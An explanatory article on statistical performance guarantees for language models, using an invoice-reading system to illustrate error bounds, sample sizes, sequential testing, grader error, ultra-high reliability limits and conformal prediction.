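# Performance guarantees for language models as a test of robustness and control

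## What is a guaranteed performance level?

A performance guarantee for a language model is an advance claim that its error rate on a specified task will not exceed a stated limit. It includes a confidence level and a list of assumptions, and it can cover the model alone or a larger system around it. Statisticians obtain such guarantees by scoring a sample of the system's answers. Other methods let the system decline doubtful requests, compute a bound on the worst case, or prove the result outright. Companies are interested because they could use guarantees to decide when a model can work without a person checking every answer. The ability to give and keep guarantees has also been proposed as a test of whether a model is robust and under control.

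A company might use a language model to read its suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, the system returns one number, the amount due, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) marks it right or wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) includes a made-up invoice that lists 51,000 rupees for sensor modules, 9,750 for calibration and freight, and 10,772.50 in tax, for a total of 71,522.50. The system is right if it returns 71,522.50 and wrong if it returns anything else, such as the subtotal of 60,750.00 or the total with the decimal point misplaced.

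### Why a score is not a promise

A language model writes by sampling. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. So a model asked twice for the amount on the same invoice can answer correctly the first time and incorrectly the second.

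Developers can set a model's temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token, but the output often still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the sum slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks. Everything after that token may then change. In the company's test, which tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts, 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, which first diverged around the 103rd token. An amount due is much shorter than that, so a reader that returns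 only the number is probably less exposed than one that writes out its reasoning first. Once engineers had fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, though a repeatable answer may still be wrong.

Benchmark scores have a different limitation, which is that they only measure past performance on a fixed set of test questions with known answers. If the invoice reader got 990 of 1,000 test invoices right, 99% is its accuracy on those invoices on that run. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to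 account for chance in which questions were selected. For the same reason, ten errors in 1,000 invoices would not support a promise of an error rate of at most 1%, since a somewhat worse system could have made only ten errors on an easy sample.

### The parts of a guarantee

Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, a method for testing language models, observe that "always correct" may be too strict a requirement and suggest "correct at least 95% of the time on a random prompt" instead. Almost every term in that requirement must be defined before anyone can check it. For the invoice reader, a complete version of "at most 1% wrong, with 95% confidence" might look like this.

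| Part | Invoice reader |
|---|---|
| System | One model version, with its instructions, its settings and any checks around it |
| Task specification | Supplier invoices reaching one company's accounts office over six months, in the mix in which they arrive |
| Scoring rule (part of the task specification) | Right if within half a cent of the amount payable now, otherwise wrong |
| Error level (α) | At most 1% of the amounts returned are wrong |
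| Confidence (1 − δ) | 95% |
| Assumptions | New invoices resemble the scored ones statistically; the grader marks correctly; nobody alters the system |
| Abstention | Doubtful invoices go to a clerk and do not count as errors; the company reports how many |

The half-cent tolerance comes from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a confidence layer for reading financial documents at the Singapore bank OCBC. Their rule strips out currency signs and identifies the decimal separator, so 1.250,00 and 1,250.00 count as the same amount. They also had to define "due" as the sum payable now, so on a bill of 1,000 with 400 already paid, the right answer is 600. A right-or-wrong rule like this counts a one-cent error and a tenfold overpayment as equally wrong. Lonkar wants separate limits for critical errors, set before anyone looks at the test results.

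The 95% describes the procedure that issues the guarantee, not the chance that a given amount is right. The company collects a calibration set of examples scored before deployment and uses it to set a threshold or to decide whether the system passes. By bad luck, the set may contain unusually easy invoices, and a system with a true error rate of 3% could then receive the guarantee. A confidence of 1 − δ limits the chance of such a mistake to δ, here 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which deals with graders that make mistakes, describes the same quantity as the risk of falsely certifying an unreliable model. *ThinkJev* (2026), a paper on models that make automated decisions, states the full guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the error rate among accepted answers on new data from the same distribution is at most α.

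A guarantee stated without a confidence level can hold on average and still fail about half the time. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the fields the system accepted, using 13,859 fields that a Claude model had read from 800 receipts. Over 40 random splits of the receipts into calibration and test halves, the error rate averaged 9.6% but exceeded 10% in 19 splits. Gurram therefore declines to call this result a certificate, which is a computed bound that comes with its proof or statistical argument.

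Most statistical guarantees also assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the cases met in use are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. Invoices fit it less well, partly because they come in clusters. Those from one supplier share a layout and may well go wrong together, so Lonkar warns against counting them as independent observations. In Gurram's receipts, the clustering of errors cut the effective size of the calibration set roughly in half. A new supplier or a cheaper scanner can also change the source, causing a distribution shift, a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use. The arithmetic behind the guarantee is still correct after a shift, but it applies to the earlier mix of invoices, not the current one.

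Abstention means that the system declines to answer or passes the request to a person. The answer rate is the share of requests on which it does not abstain. Researchers often call the answer rate coverage and the error rate among answers selective risk, as *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) does. A guarantee of at most 1% error must specify whether the 1% refers to answered invoices or to all invoices. If the system answers 600 of 1,000 invoices and gets 9 wrong, its error rate is 1.5% of answers but 0.9% of requests, so it meets the guarantee only if the 1% refers to all invoices. A system that sends every invoice to a clerk meets any error level, so α means little without the answer rate. Clerks also make mistakes, and Lonkar would have companies record how often a reviewer accepts a wrong amount or changes a right one.

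### Guarantees that sound alike

Two guarantees with the same error level and confidence can mean very different things. Let r(x) be the probability that the reader gets invoice x wrong, and let μ be the base error rate, which is the system's error rate when it answers every request. Then μ is the average of r(x) over the invoices as they arrive.

An average-case guarantee limits μ. A worst-case guarantee limits r(x) for every invoice in a stated set, including any that an attacker picks. Suppose a dishonest supplier finds a layout that always makes the reader return ten times the true amount. Twenty such invoices among 10,000 add at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, so an average-case guarantee of 1% can still hold even though the attack works every time. The first such invoice would violate a worst-case guarantee that covers the layout.

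An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of request, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose 95% of invoices come from long-standing suppliers, with 0.5% errors, and the other 5% come from new suppliers, with 10% errors. The overall rate is 0.975%, which is within the limit. A separate guarantee for each kind of request would reveal the problem with new suppliers. Such gaps do occur. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested two now-old models on synthetic Spanish electricity bills and found that difficulty depended mainly on the bill's template. They also cite earlier work on the same collection with a simpler kind of machine learning, which had a precision of 91.86% on templates seen in training and 67.20% on new ones.

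A guarantee also depends on which components count as part of the system. Jin and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a public collection of real invoices, and its values were correct only 51.7% of the time across 19 kinds of field. The model alone cannot be guaranteed at α = 10% if it has to answer everything. Using its own stated confidence to select the safe answers let only 1.6% of fields skip human review at a 10% error target. The researchers then added a second model for comparison, along with checks on whether the print was legible, whether the value was where such values usually appear on the page, and whether the sums added up. With these additions, 49.4% of fields could skip review at the same target. A guarantee based on that result applies only to the whole system, and no longer holds if someone removes the second model.

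The last distinction is whether the randomness is in the prompt or in the output. Consider two invoice readers, A and B, each with μ = 1% on the same 10,000 invoices. Reader A gets the same 100 invoices wrong on every run and all the others right. Reader B has a 1% chance of error on any invoice, each time it runs. For A, the randomness is all in which invoice arrives as the prompt, while for B it is all in the output. Running B three times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its errors, if the runs are independent, but would not help A. To reduce A's errors, the company could find the 100 invoices it gets wrong, work out what they have in common and send invoices of that kind to a clerk.

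Real models mix the two. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. The models were more consistent on any one question in the set of word problems about simple tables than in the set on logical fallacies, but they varied more between questions. Jin and colleagues found that many of their invoice errors were like reader A's, with the same wrong value on every sample, so agreement between repeated runs was poor evidence of correctness. A guarantee can also cover only the variation in outputs for a single input. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a procedure that fixes one input, samples outputs repeatedly and bounds r(x) for that input, provided the outputs are independent given the input. The company could use such a bound to judge how far to trust the reader on one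 particular invoice, but not on next month's invoices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with a 70% success rate on a task may fail on any given attempt.

### Robustness, controllability and the engineering precedent

NIST, following an international standard, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance across a variety of situations. A guarantee has to limit that variety, so robustness then means keeping the stated performance when inputs or conditions vary within a stated range, such as any scan above a certain resolution or any rewording of the instructions that keeps their meaning. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks provides for both formal and statistical ways of demonstrating robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures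 robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An invoice reader that is right 60% of the time in both conditions therefore scores 1, the maximum. A guarantee is more demanding because it also specifies the level of performance.

Controllability is the degree to which a user or developer can bring a model's output to a chosen target from any starting point. For the invoice reader, the starting point is the invoice plus any text the model has already processed. The target might be the amount in euros instead of rupees, or the word "refer" whenever the total is illegible. A robust model can still be hard to control. For example, an invoice reader that always returns the total with tax, however the developer words a request for the subtotal, may be very steady at that one task.

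Numerical promises are common in older branches of engineering. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note in their survey of safety-critical industries, and an aircraft system must meet its target before it enters service. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, with higher levels permitting a smaller probability of dangerous failure. In both cases the number depends on how serious the failure would be. Engineers tolerate a faulty reading lamp far more often than a failure that brings down the aircraft. Compared with the aviation target, 1% per invoice is a very weak promise, though a wrong invoice does much less harm.

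Carchidi's *Performance (Not) Guaranteed* argues that the AI industry has abandoned this custom and now readily deploys models without guarantees. Carchidi uses "guarantee" to mean performance reliable enough to do without regular human oversight. The proposal that links guarantees to safety starts from the same custom and adds that if developers can promise a level of performance and keep it under varied conditions, that is evidence that the model is robust and that they can control it.

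## How many test cases does a guarantee need?

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to pass a test without any errors. Suppose the company draws n invoices independently from its normal flow, and the reader's true error rate is μ. Each answer is right with probability 1 − μ, so all n are right with probability (1 − μ)^n. If μ is above the error level α, this probability is below (1 − α)^n. So if the company chooses n to make (1 − α)^n at most δ, and issues the guarantee only when all n answers are right, a reader with an error rate above α will get the guarantee with probability at most δ.

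This is the zero-failure bound. Solving it for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/α, so cutting the error level tenfold requires ten times as many cases. The last column below assumes a clerk takes 30 seconds to check an answer and works 1,800 hours a year.

| Error level (α) | Right answers needed, with no errors | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
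| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 14 years |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | About 14,000 years |

A good reader can easily fail such a test. A reader with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what a 1% guarantee allows, gets 299 invoices in a row right only 22% of the time. The company could run a longer test that allows one error. The chance of at most one error in n cases is (1 − α)^n + nα(1 − α)^(n−1), and for α = 1% it first drops below 5% at n = 473. A test that allows two errors needs 628 cases.

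### Bounds that allow for errors

The same reasoning works for any number of errors. If x of n answers are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate p at which x or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = δ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits δ equally between an upper and a lower bound. With no errors, the upper bound is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), which first falls below 1% at 368 cases. A company that only needs an upper bound on the error rate can use the one-sided version, which needs only 299 cases.

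Clopper-Pearson requires each answer to be scored as right or wrong. A company might prefer to score each invoice by the size of the mistake, as a share of the amount due and capped at 100%, so that a one-cent slip counts for almost nothing. Hoeffding's bound works for any score between 0 and 1. If the average score on n test cases is m, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average is at most m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). The margin added to m is the same whether the scores are all alike or vary widely.

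The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance V. In its usual form, the upper limit is m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)). When the scores vary little, the square-root term is small, and the last term soon becomes small too because it shrinks faster as n grows. The table applies all three bounds to right-or-wrong answers at 95% confidence.

| Bound | Upper limit after 10 errors in 1,000 | Error-free cases needed for α = 1% |
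|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.69% | 299 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.72% | 862 |
| Hoeffding | 4.87% | 14,979 |

Clopper-Pearson is the bound to use for right-or-wrong answers. For graded scores, empirical Bernstein is usually tighter than Hoeffding if most scores are nearly the same, as with an invoice reader that is rarely far off. Hoeffding is tighter when scores vary widely or the sample is small. With 1,000 scores, half of them 0 and half 1, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points and empirical Bernstein's is 5.2.

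### Stopping early

A company might check the results after 299 invoices, continue to 473 if it has found one error, and continue to 628 if it has found two. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of certifying a reader whose true error rate is exactly 1%. Together, the three tests have a 9.3% chance because the reader has three opportunities to pass, and each additional check raises that chance further. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

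One way to build such a sequence is to track the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with one euro and bets against the claim that the reader's error rate is 1% or more. The odds are fair if the rate is exactly 1%. Under one cautious strategy, the capital grows by about 0.505% after each right answer and halves after each error. If the claim is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most one in 20. The company can check the capital after every invoice and issue the guarantee as soon as it reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses the same threshold.

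Statisticians call the capital an e-value. With the cautious strategy, it reaches 20 after 595 right answers, or after 734 invoices if one answer is wrong. Staking everything each time would instead multiply the capital by 1/0.99 after each right answer and wipe it out at the first error. The capital would then reach 20 after 299 right answers in a row, so the zero-failure test is a special case of betting. To get a full confidence sequence, the company runs a separate game against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the capital has not yet reached 1/δ. Hsu and Shekhar note that betting tends to give narrower intervals than Hoeffding-type bounds, though usually without a simple formula for their width.

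E-values also suit auditors who choose what to test next based on earlier results, because they stay valid under any scheme for sampling and stopping, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains. Bayesian statistics offers another way to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) starts from the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior (the beliefs held before the test), whatever rule ended the test. But the conclusion is only as good as the prior, and it does not by itself limit how often the company certifies a bad reader.

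### One failure in a billion

Engineers faced the problem of testing for very low failure rates long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

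The requirement is defensible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The paper also reaches the same conclusion about testing with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of completing another billion.

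Fixing faults as they appear does not help much, because the most frequent ones show up first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair no longer fully applies. The invoice reader therefore needs a fresh test whenever the model version changes or an instruction is reworded.

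An assessor need not start from ignorance, because the developers may have built good systems before. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much this helps. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far short of near-certainty. A stronger prior would raise this figure, but choosing one would mean assuming most of the conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more careful method, in which the assessor considers every prior that fits the evidence, updates each one with the test results and reports the worst answer. This avoids false precision, but it can't support a strong claim if the evidence is weak.

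Redundancy can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether the redundant systems fail on the same inputs. If three invoice readers each have a 1% error rate and make their errors independently, a majority vote is wrong on only about 0.03% of invoices. If they tend to fail on the same invoices, the vote can be wrong on as many as 1.5%. Butler and Finelli give a similar example of three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they do not. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are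 harder than others for every version. The company could measure how often its readers fail together, but confirming a very low rate would again take a very large number of test cases.

A structural argument calculates the reliability of a system from that of its parts. It works well for electronic components that wear out. In software, the diagram of how the parts interact usually comes from the design, so the calculation doesn't account for mistakes in the design. Littlewood and Strigini have a similar reservation about proofs, which apply to a formal description of a program and not to the program in use. They think combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind does, but can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

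Butler and Finelli accept that the infeasibility argument is weaker for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 1.3 years. An invoice reader is closer to this case than to an aircraft's flight controls, since many copies of a model can read archived invoices at once, but someone must still determine whether each answer is right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt is now whether the testing equipment and the grader can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because what testing can show depends on the system and the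 budget.

Ordinary testing can easily check a language model against an error level of 1% or 0.1%, and a company with a reliable automatic grader could test for much lower levels. Testing for one error in a million with human graders is very expensive, so researchers have developed special ways of sampling rare failures.

### When the count overstates the evidence

All of these numbers assume independent cases. Suppose the 299 invoices come in batches of ten from the same supplier, and the reader gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then contains only about 30 independent cases, and 30 successes show only that the error rate is below 9.5%. Real errors are rarely linked this closely, but Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation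 can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when tests may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor can even become more doubtful as successes accumulate. This can happen because a long streak also fits a mediocre system whose successes come in runs.

Benchmarks have a less visible form of this problem. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that whoever writes a benchmark tends to phrase all its questions in similar ways, so the phrasings are not independent draws from the ways people might ask. They compared the original wording of eight sets of questions with many rewordings, using seven small and now dated open models. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the model scored systematically higher or lower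 on the original wording than on the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points. Adding more questions in the same style would not remove this bias. Jo and Wilson propose generating several wordings of each question and treating them as a single cluster when estimating uncertainty.

Reusing a test set while tuning the system also makes the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the reader's instructions, all with a true error rate of 1%, and each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of versions. This raises the zero-failure count from 299 to 597 for 20 versions, and only to 986 for 1,000. The correction works if the engineers list the versions before seeing any results. If they rewrite the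 instructions to fix errors they found in the test, they need new invoices for the final test. *Noisy but Valid* likewise calls for a separate set of examples to choose a grader.

### Graders that make mistakes

A grader can miss errors or flag correct answers as wrong. If it misses half of the wrong amounts and never flags a right one, 299 cases with no flagged errors show only that the error rate is below about 2%. Grading mistakes matter most when the grader is itself a language model, which companies use because human marking is slow and expensive.

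*Noisy but Valid* shows how to correct for the grader's mistakes. People and the model grader mark the same small sample of answers. Comparing their marks gives the grader's hit rate h, the share of wrong answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of right answers it flags. If the reader's true error rate were exactly α, the grader would flag a share f + (h − f)α of its answers. The grader then marks a much larger sample, and the company certifies the reader only if the flagged share is below that figure by a margin that allows for chance in both samples. In simulations with 100 human marks, 10,000 model marks and an error level of 25%, the method kept the rate of false certification at about the intended 5%. It also certified good systems more often than a test using the human marks alone, provided the grader was accurate enough.

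An error level of α = 1% is much harder to certify. If the reader's true error rate were exactly 1%, a grader that flags 90% of wrong amounts and 2% of right ones would flag 2.88% of the answers. With only 100 human marks, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the reader passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 0.5% of its answers. Even a flawless reader would fail, because the grader would still flag 2% of its answers. *Noisy but Valid* also includes a formula for when a model grader is worth using. By that formula, this grader helps if the error level is 25% and the true error rate is 20%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, it helps only if its false-alarm rate drops to about 0.2%. The paper describes its control of false certification as valid for finite samples, but its theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. It lists rare failures among the cases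 where the approximation may be poor.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, tried to certify the grader itself. They worked with guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful. They trained only a very small adjustment to each model, then compressed the adjustment and counted its length in bits. Their bound on the grader's error on new cases depends on its error on the training examples and on the adjustment's length, since a short adjustment has little room to memorise the examples. The bound therefore needs no separate test set. For one guardrail model, sharing a single rounding scale across the model's layers cut the adjustment from 576 bits to 80. If a grader misclassified 10% of 10,000 training examples, their formula would limit its error rate on new cases to about 21% with the longer adjustment and 14%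 with the shorter one, at 95% confidence. Across five guardrail models and four benchmarks, the shared scale gave the tightest bound every time.

The certificate holds only while the model being graded, its instructions and the mix of requests stay the same. Also, a grader certified at a 14% error rate cannot by itself support a guarantee as strict as 1%, because the invoice reader's true error rate can be as high as the share of answers flagged plus the grader's own error rate.

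When there is no single right answer, a guarantee can only cover how often the grader agrees with people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked models to pick the response that people preferred out of 5, 10 or 20. An existing method accepts a model's choice when the model's confidence is high, assuming that higher confidence means better agreement. That assumption held less often as the number of responses grew. When Qwen2.5-72B graded a set of summaries, a stricter confidence threshold gave worse agreement than a looser one in 14% of comparisons with 5 responses and 34% with 20.

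Li and colleagues therefore split the task in two. The grader first draws up a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α, and then either picks one response from it or declines. If the second step has an error level of ε, agreement with the human choice on the accepted cases is at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% when both levels are 10%. They tested nine graders on four datasets, with 1,000 random splits for each combination, and their method met its targets more often than the earlier one while declining fewer cases. The combined guarantee assumes that greater confidence does not make the shortlist less likely to contain the favourite, which they checked on their data but did not prove. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) likewise guarantees a grader's error rate only on the cases it does not pass to a person, and has an uncertain grader search the web before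 passing a case on.

### Fewer labels for the same interval

If scoring is the main expense, and the company has records of how earlier readers did on the same archive of invoices, it can use them to predict which invoices the new reader might get wrong and test those more often. To avoid exaggerating the error rate, it gives each result a weight inversely proportional to that invoice's chance of selection. An invoice with ten times the usual chance counts for a tenth as much. Better predictions make the interval narrower, and the weighting keeps poor predictions from biasing the estimate.

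Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this approach on the records of about 4,400 models and 21,600 benchmark questions. They used the older half of the models as history and evaluated the newer half. On one set of 12,000 questions, 1,500 carefully chosen questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones, and the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The 95% rate is only approximate because the theory behind it applies to large samples. A simple bound that holds at any sample size would have been useless, because with 1,200 questions its margin was 157 percentage points either way, which is wider than the whole range of possible scores.

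The interval also describes accuracy only on that fixed set of questions, so for the invoice reader it would apply to the archive, not to next month's invoices. *CELEUS* estimates the error rate on new cases from the same source, and its intervals stay valid however often the company checks them. Hsu and Shekhar studied the fixed-set problem with confidence sequences and found that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules. The savings depend heavily on having earlier results. When Wu and colleagues had none for a benchmark and borrowed from another, the gain fell from about fivefold to at most 1.32 times. A company testing its first invoice reader will therefore probably have to score nearly as many invoices as the standard formulas require.

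## Can a system meet a guarantee by declining some requests?

Scoring more invoices gives the company a better estimate of the reader's error rate but doesn't lower it. If the reader gets 5% of invoices wrong and the company needs 1%, the reader could return an amount only when its confidence is high. It could also return a shortlist of amounts or leave out the least certain details. Each option gives up some output in exchange for fewer errors, and the company can use a calibration set to work out how much it has to give up.

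### Conformal prediction

Most of these methods derive from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose each invoice shows several amounts, and the model reading it assigns each amount a confidence between 0 and 1. The company wants a shortlist that includes the amount due 95% of the time, so α is 5%.

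1. The company collects 99 invoices whose right amounts it knows. It gives each invoice a score, which is 1 minus the reader's confidence in the right amount. A high score means the reader had little confidence in the right amount.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. With n calibration cases, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new invoice, it computes 1 minus the confidence for every amount on the page and lists the amounts that score no higher than the threshold.

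The right amount is on the list whenever its score is at or below the threshold. If the new invoice is exchangeable with the other 99 and there are no ties, the score of its right amount is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The right amount is missing only if its score is one of the five highest, which has a 5% chance.

This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is accurate. Poor confidence values only make the lists longer, and in the worst case a list contains every amount on the page. The method isn't overcautious either. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) notes that the true rate is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

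The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new invoices. A particular calibration set of 99 invoices has a 44% chance of producing a true rate below 95%. If the company also wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, it can use the 98th smallest score as its threshold, which reduces the chance of a lower rate to 3.9%.

The 95% also applies to all invoices together, not separately to those with short lists. Suppose the company pays automatically whenever the list has just one amount, and sends the other invoices to a clerk. If 60% of the lists have one amount, the 5% of invoices whose lists miss the correct amount could all be among them, and up to 8.3% of the automatic payments could be wrong.

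### Controlling an expected loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to losses other than right or wrong, such as the share of an invoice's charges that the reader misses. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i. The loss must never exceed some maximum B and must never increase as λ rises. The company then uses the lowest λ for which

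(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new case is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, specifies that this expectation, too, covers both the calibration data and the new case.

For the invoice reader, λ could be the confidence required before it returns an amount. The loss is 1 if the reader answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or declines. With 999 calibration invoices and α = 1%, the company picks the lowest threshold at which the reader gives at most 9 wrong answers. The extra B, here 1, covers the case where the reader also gets the new invoice wrong.

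The proof starts with a hypothetical threshold, the lowest one that gives at most 10 wrong answers among all 1,000 invoices, including the new one. Exchangeability means the new invoice is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 1%. The company's actual threshold is at least as high, because the company counts the new invoice as wrong when choosing it. A higher threshold can't increase the loss, so the actual expected loss is also at most 1%.

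Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, where the loss was the share of a growth's pixels that a model failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The guarantee for the invoice reader limits wrong answers as a share of all invoices. It does not limit the error rate among the amounts returned, which can go up as the threshold rises. If the reader answers 100 invoices and gets 2 wrong, the error rate is 2%. If a higher threshold then removes 50 right answers and no wrong ones, the rate becomes 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with λ, the expected loss under their rule may be close to the maximum.

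*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two repairs. The first replaces each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at any more cautious setting. This keeps the guarantee for a calibration set of any size, but can make the system much more cautious than necessary. The second averages the losses before applying the same correction. This gives a lower estimate of the loss, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. A company that wants to limit the error rate among answers can instead test candidate thresholds one at a time, using the bounds for ordinary test results.

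### Several answers instead of one

Conformal prediction would require scoring every text a language model could write, and there are far too many to score. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) therefore calibrates the process of drawing answers from the model. The system draws one answer at a time and discards it if the model gave it a low probability or if it closely resembles an earlier one. It stops when its confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. The researchers tested many combinations of thresholds for probability, similarity and confidence on calibration data, corrected for the number of tests, and kept the combinations that met the error level with 95% confidence. If no combination passes, the method returns no setting.

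They tried the method on three tasks, with models that are now very old:

- **Chest X-ray reports.** A report was acceptable if an automatic labeller found the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report.
- **News summaries.** A summary had to overlap sufficiently with one written by a person.
- **Trivia questions.** An answer had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters.

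At every error level tested, the average share of sets without an acceptable answer stayed at or below the target. Meeting the target requires extra computing and larger sets. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop drawing answers produced sets less than half as large, averaged over the error levels, as drawing a fixed number. Very low error levels can be impossible to achieve, because no threshold helps if all 20 draws are wrong.

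Like majority voting, drawing several answers helps only when the errors vary from run to run. If each draw is right with probability p, independently of the others, the system needs ln α / ln(1 − p) draws, rounded up, for a set that contains a right answer with probability at least 1 − α. An invoice reader that is right half the time on a given invoice needs five draws for α = 5%, and a clerk must still choose among the amounts in the set.

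*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the three thresholds with one. On the same trivia questions and model, its sets were shorter at most error levels, because calibrating each threshold separately had made the earlier method too cautious. *Conf-Gen* also lets the loss rise with caution in individual cases, as long as it does not rise on average, given the information from calibration. This matters when a system passes a question to a series of stronger models, because a stronger model will sometimes do worse on a particular question.

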